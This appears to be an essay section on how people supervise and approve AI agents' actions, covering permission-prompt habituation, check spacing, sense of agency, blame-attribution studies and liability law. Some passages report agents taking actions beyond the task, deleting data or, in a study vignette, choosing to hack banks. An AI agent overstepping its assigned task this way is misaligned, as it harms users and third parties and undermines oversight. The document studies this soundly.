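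Anthropic takes the gradual rise in automatic approval as a sign of growing trust, and some of that trust was probably justified. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic staff doubled, while the number of times staff had to step in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The increase in interruptions also suggests that experienced users were still paying attention. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information.

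The survey in *Let the Agent Do It?* partly supports this reading. Of the 107 software practitioners who answered its questions about permissions, 57% were more willing to grant a permission if they trusted the tool or its maker. And 77% said they took more care in checking requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, as someone with well-calibrated trust would.

The other explanation is habituation, in which people respond less to a prompt because they have seen it so often. A third of the practitioners said they had become less careful over time, and 21% approved requests by default. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 people who used agents said they chose "Always Allow" to get rid of the prompts, and only three read them carefully. He and colleagues found that people with more experience of automated assistants trusted the agent more, but their trust matched the agent's results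 slightly less well.

The two are hard to separate because they produce much the same behaviour. Someone who has seen 50 harmless requests has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless and will save time by reading it less closely. But trust in the agent doesn't explain why a person would approve a clearly dangerous command after reading it. If the testers' behaviour is at all typical, many people aren't reading, whether or not the agent has earned their trust.

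The usage figures don't show how much of the change is due to trust. Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some new users may not have found the setting to change this yet. People who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session, leaving mostly those who liked it. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

The figures do show a change in when people supervise. An experienced user who has turned off prompts can still stop an agent that spends ten minutes on the wrong approach, but not one that deletes a folder in half a second. Watching and interrupting therefore works well for slow mistakes in work that can be redone, but users still need to decide beforehand on actions that can't be undone.

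### When approval works

Approval is most likely to be a real decision when requests are rare enough that people have time to read them. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) tested a few checks placed at calculated points during a task. Of the 48 participants, 81% preferred this to checking only at the end. Participants also finished about 14% faster, because they caught errors before the agent had built on them.

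A simplified calculation shows how far apart the checks should be. Suppose each check takes the user c seconds, each of the agent's steps takes t seconds, and each step has a small chance p of going wrong. If she checks every k steps and notices every error, the agent has to redo about k/2 steps per error. The time lost per step is then

c/k + p × t × k/2

which is lowest when

k = √(2c / (p × t))

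With a 30-second check, 20-second steps and a 2% chance of error, the best interval between checks is about 12 steps. If the chance of error falls to 0.5%, the interval rises to about 24 steps. An agent that makes a quarter as many errors should therefore ask half as often. The formula includes only lost time, so an agent should still stop before it pays for something or deletes it, however recent the last check was.

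Asking less often isn't enough by itself. In the simulated day, a model approved eight harmless actions for another group, leaving them ten requests instead of 18. They let through 46% of the actions that went beyond the task, no better than the 40% among people who decided on all 18 themselves. Eighteen short requests may be too few to tire anyone, so this doesn't show that hundreds are harmless. But it suggests that people won't automatically use the time they save to read more carefully.

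Each request should also cover something the user can judge. "Run this script" is too small because the user can't tell what it leads to, and a long plan can be too large because it hides choices the agent hasn't made yet. "Send the auditor this file, which contains individual invoices" is about right because it names an outcome the user can compare with what she asked for. She still has to look before she agrees, unlike the 11 drivers who approved a lane change without checking the mirror.

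Finally, the user should have information that the agent lacks. Claude Code's most common reason for stopping on its own (35% of the time) is to offer a choice between approaches, and the user may well have a preference she never mentioned. She has less to contribute when the question is whether a command is technically dangerous, because an automated check can judge that better than most people do and isn't affected by fatigue. But the check's typical mistake was to misjudge what the user had agreed to, which only she knows. If a traveller's agent finds a cheaper fare that can't be refunded, it needs to ask how likely her meeting is to move, not whether the payment page is genuine.

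## Who is held responsible when an agent acts?

Suppose a traveller asks an AI for a flight to Oslo on Thursday 11 March and ends up with a ticket for Thursday 18 March. "Who is responsible?" can mean who caused the mistake, who feels responsible for it, whom other people blame, or who legally has to pay.

If an AI recommends a flight on the wrong date and an employee buys the ticket, the recommendation and her purchase both cause the mistake. She will probably feel foolish, her manager will probably blame her for not checking the date, and she owes the airline the fare. If an AI agent buys the ticket, her request is still one of the causes, but she didn't choose the date. She may feel less responsible, and her manager may blame the agent or its maker more, but she normally still owes the airline the fare.

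### Feeling responsible

The sense of agency is the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. Psychologists can measure it using intentional binding, in which the delay between an action and its effect seems shorter when people act voluntarily than when the same movement is involuntary. Researchers take a longer perceived delay as a sign of a weaker sense of agency.

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) used this method in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* with 13 people from a French aerospace laboratory who had no particular flying expertise. Each supervised a simulated aircraft whose heading had to change when another aircraft blocked its path. In one version, participants chose the new heading, dialled it in and pressed a button to carry it out. In another, the computer displayed a heading and they did the rest. In a third, the computer also dialled it in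 and they only pressed the button. In the last, the computer did everything while they watched. These versions correspond closely to no help, advice, approval before action and full autonomy.

A message then showed whether the manoeuvre had worked, and participants estimated how long the message had taken to appear. After every nine manoeuvres, they also rated how strongly they felt they had caused them. On both measures, their sense of agency fell with each step towards full automation, including the step where the computer began recommending headings. People may therefore start to feel less responsible before an AI takes any action.

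The ratings partly reflect the facts, since people who only watched had caused less. The time estimates are harder to explain that way, but they showed no clear effect at the shortest delay, and in the last version people timed the delay from a light because they had no button to press. The experiment also didn't measure whether people felt guilty about a mistake, which is different from feeling that they caused a manoeuvre.

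Giving instructions may also weaken a person's sense of agency. The review *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes an experiment in which people felt less agency when they ordered someone else to act than when they acted themselves. The orders were coercive, so the experiment is only loosely comparable to a traveller instructing her AI agent. In another experiment in the review, people felt more agency when they had more options. A traveller who picks one of eleven flights might therefore feel more responsible than one who approves a single suggestion.

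### Blame for choosing and blame for carrying out

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied what a person and an AI each contributed to the same crime. Participants read about money stolen by hacking bank accounts and rated each party's blame from 0 to 100. The two ratings didn't have to add up to 100.

| What happened | Blame for the person | Blame for the AI |
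|---|---|---|
| The AI told the person to hack banks, and the person did it | 87 | 57 |
| The person told the AI to hack banks, and the AI did it | 87 | 47 |
| The person asked the AI for money, and the AI chose to hack banks | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the aim and the method | 49 | 73 |

Participants blamed the person just as much for ordering the hack as for carrying it out. Blame shifted toward the AI when it chose the method, but did not shift further when it also chose the aim. On this evidence, a traveller who names the exact flight and has an agent pay for it would get most of the blame if the flight was a bad choice. If she asked only for "a flight to Oslo", more of the blame would go to the agent.

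The first row is the closest to advice, but it comes from a separate experiment, and the AI gave an instruction rather than a suggestion. People may also blame an agent less for an accident, such as buying a ticket for the wrong Thursday, than for a deliberate crime like hacking.

When Carro and Lagnado added to their scenario a developer who had skipped safety tests or ignored the results, participants blamed the user less but the AI about as much as before. A manager might blame a traveller less after hearing that the agent's developer had released it without proper testing.

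People also shift some responsibility to an AI that only advises, and away from the person who follows it. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), people judged decision makers who had followed selfish advice. On a scale where higher scores meant more responsibility shifted to the adviser, the average was 38 for a human adviser and 36 for an AI. The difference was statistically significant but very small.

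### When the person and the machine both make a mistake

If an agent proposes a ticket for the wrong day and the traveller approves it, both have made a mistake. Awad, Levine and colleagues studied cases like this using stories about cars that killed pedestrians (*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, 2018). Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could intervene, and either driver could be a human or a machine.

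When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver about equally whether it was a human or a machine. When the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, participants blamed the human more than the machine, by 17 points in one study and 13 in another. The machine's average blame rating as main driver was 68 when the second driver was also a machine and 57 when it was a human, although the main driver had done the same thing in both cases.

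These figures combine ratings of blame with ratings of causation, and the machine's rating also includes the car company. Participants thought the human and the machine were equally competent, so a belief that machines can't help their mistakes doesn't explain the gap. The gap did not appear in a third study, where drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

If the result carries over to software, adding an approval step could protect an agent's maker from blame even if it prevents few errors, because the maker could point to a person who had approved the action.

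### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how a person can take the blame for a system they could barely control, which protects the system and the company behind it. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish developed the idea from well-known accidents with automated systems, including the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447, and their media coverage.

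A user who approves an agent's actions can easily be blamed for the agent's mistakes, because people often approve bad requests and the request itself may hide the problem. If an agent books travel for the wrong date and the prompt shows only "Confirm purchase: $240", the traveller who approves it looks responsible for the date even though she had no chance to notice it.

One reply is that users have more control than Elish's operators had. A plant operator doesn't pick the control system, whereas a traveller chooses her agent, sets its spending limit and enjoys the time it saves. Many people seem to agree that such a choice carries responsibility. Carro and Lagnado's participants rated the user's blame at about 50 even when the user had only asked for money. Awad and colleagues' participants assigned some blame to passengers in fully autonomous cars, perhaps because the passengers had chosen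 to get in.

But people who blame a passenger with no controls may be doing what Elish warns about, so such ratings can't settle how much blame a user deserves. It makes more sense to ask what she could have foreseen and prevented. If she let the agent buy non-refundable tickets without asking, she accepted the risk of being stuck with one, though she didn't in the same sense accept the risk that it would confuse two Thursdays, unless it had done so before. If the prompt clearly showed the date and she approved it without reading it, much of the blame is fairly hers. A user whose employer requires the agent deserves less blame, since he chose neither the agent nor its limits.

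### Where the AI's share of the blame goes

An AI can't pay compensation, so a court has to divide the fault among people and companies. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to the blame that people would have given to the AI. In the study, 199 Americans acting as mock jurors each judged two cases, such as one in which an AI system deleted a business's data. They divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI. About 36% gave the AI a share in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI can't legally bear fault and asked everyone to divide the fault again.

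Three jurors who gave identical first answers in a case about a leaked manuscript show how differently people can react.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer from all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One juror's second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another juror's second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The third juror's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

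One gave the AI's whole share to the company. Another split it among the remaining three in proportion to their existing shares, so the company's share rose from 40% to 47% (40/85). The third moved so much fault to the victim and the user that the company ended up with a smaller share than before.

In 71 of the 97 judgements in which jurors had blamed the AI (73%), they shifted part of its share to the victim or the user. In 26 of 95 (27%), they gave the victim or the user more than they would have by keeping the proportions among the remaining parties the same. The 73% figure is the relevant one for anyone who thinks a company should answer for its AI as it would for an employee, a position that Nguyen and colleagues set out but don't fully endorse. Some jurors may also have changed their minds for unrelated reasons. The experiment can't rule this out because it had no group that divided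 the fault twice without hearing about the AI's legal status.

In the case of the wrong ticket, the traveller is both the user and the victim, so any blame that doesn't go to a company falls on her. That blame could reduce her compensation by more than her share of the fault. Some US states apply contributory negligence, under which a victim who is even 1% at fault gets no compensation. Under the more lenient rule, comparative negligence, the same victim still gets 99%.

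### What the law does about advice and actions

The best-known case about a chatbot's advice is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told him that travellers could claim its reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. The answer linked to the actual policy, which ruled out claims after the trip. Moffatt bought two tickets for a total of 1,630.36 Canadian dollars, and the airline refused the refund.

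Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had said. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It ruled that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. Business Law Today notes that the ruling is not a court decision but regards it as a useful reminder that companies are liable for their AI tools.

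Moffatt made the purchase, but the airline still had to pay, so an adviser can be liable even when a human decides whether to act on the advice. That chatbot belonged to the seller, however, and if the traveller's own agent misreads a correct page, the airline has misled nobody. She has a better case if the airline's chatbot gives her agent false information, though a court would have to decide whether relying on that information through an agent was reasonable.

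Contract law generally treats what a person's software does as the person's own act. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, allows "electronic agents" to make a valid contract even if no human reviewed what they did. This protects the airline, which can't see the instructions a customer gave her agent. The act lets individuals cancel some purchases if they made an error on an automated site that gave them no chance to correct it. Lawmakers wrote that exception for people's own mistakes, such as typing the wrong number, so it may not cover an agent's mistake. Many booking sites also show a review page before payment, which may count as a chance to correct the error.

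The traveller might instead seek compensation from the agent's maker. The European Union's revised product liability directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It imposes strict liability, so an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Nguyen and colleagues note that the directive applies to AI products released from 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, so it could help someone whose agent destroyed her family photos. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as the price of a useless ticket.

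American lawmakers have concentrated on harm to other people. The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act would set federal safety requirements for the most advanced models (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Its sponsors released a draft on 2 December 2026. The bill would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). It isn't law, has one Republican backer, and would delay most of its measures for 18 months.

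An earlier draft, the CLAIM Act, would also make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). These proposals could help the gym member whose reservation somebody else's agent cancelled. They probably wouldn't help the traveller, because she isn't a third party to her own agent's purchase.

Her best hope may therefore be the airline's cancellation policy or a promise by the agent's maker to pay for its mistakes.

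### Trust when somebody else pays

A promise to refund errors makes delegating less risky, so the traveller could use the agent more without trusting it more. A company that saw bookings rise after introducing refunds couldn't conclude that its customers trusted the agent more.

An offer of refunds can also give her a good reason to trust the agent. In the earlier example, where 5% of bookings went wrong at $200 each, full refunds would cost the agent's maker an average of $10 a trip. At an error rate of 1%, they would cost only $2. Refunds cost less for makers of reliable agents, so offering them is some evidence of reliability. It is much weaker evidence if customers miss most errors. If they notice only one in ten, even the maker of the worse agent pays just $1 a trip.

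She also has less reason to check. In the same example, her review saved an average of $4 a trip, so it was worth up to eight minutes of her time. If the maker refunds three quarters of each loss, the review saves her only $1 and is worth up to two minutes. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears the cost.

Less checking by users isn't necessarily bad overall. Suppose a user stops reviewing her agent's bookings because the maker refunds all losses from errors, and those losses rise from $6 to $10 a trip. The maker pays all of it, so it has a strong reason to improve the agent. If it halves the error rate, errors cost $5 a trip, less than when she was checking, and she also saves time. Making the maker pay works best when the maker can prevent errors more cheaply than the user can. It works less well for errors that only the user can recognise,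 such as a flight that clashes with a meeting she never mentioned.

These predictions come from arithmetic, and people may respond differently. In the experiments on repairing trust described earlier, compensation helped after a mistake of competence but not after a breach of integrity. People might similarly accept a guarantee against wrong dates but still refuse to use an agent that might spend money without permission. To test the effect on checking, researchers could give everyone the same agent with the same record, randomly assign who pays for its errors, and plant a few errors. They could then measure how much people in each group trust the agent, how often they delegate to it, and how many errors they catch.

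Making users pay for every error might not make them check carefully either. Some would check more, and others would stop using the agent. Users also need enough time and information to find the errors, or the threat of paying will only make them anxious. A weaker sense of agency might lead people to check less even when they have to pay, but Berberian and colleagues left it to later research to test whether people who feel more in control also perform better.

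Refunds don't give users a reason to check whether their agents have harmed others. For example, a user whose agent took someone else's place in a gym class got what she wanted and has nothing to claim. Making developers liable to third parties would give them a reason to prevent such harm, but the user would still have little reason to look for it.
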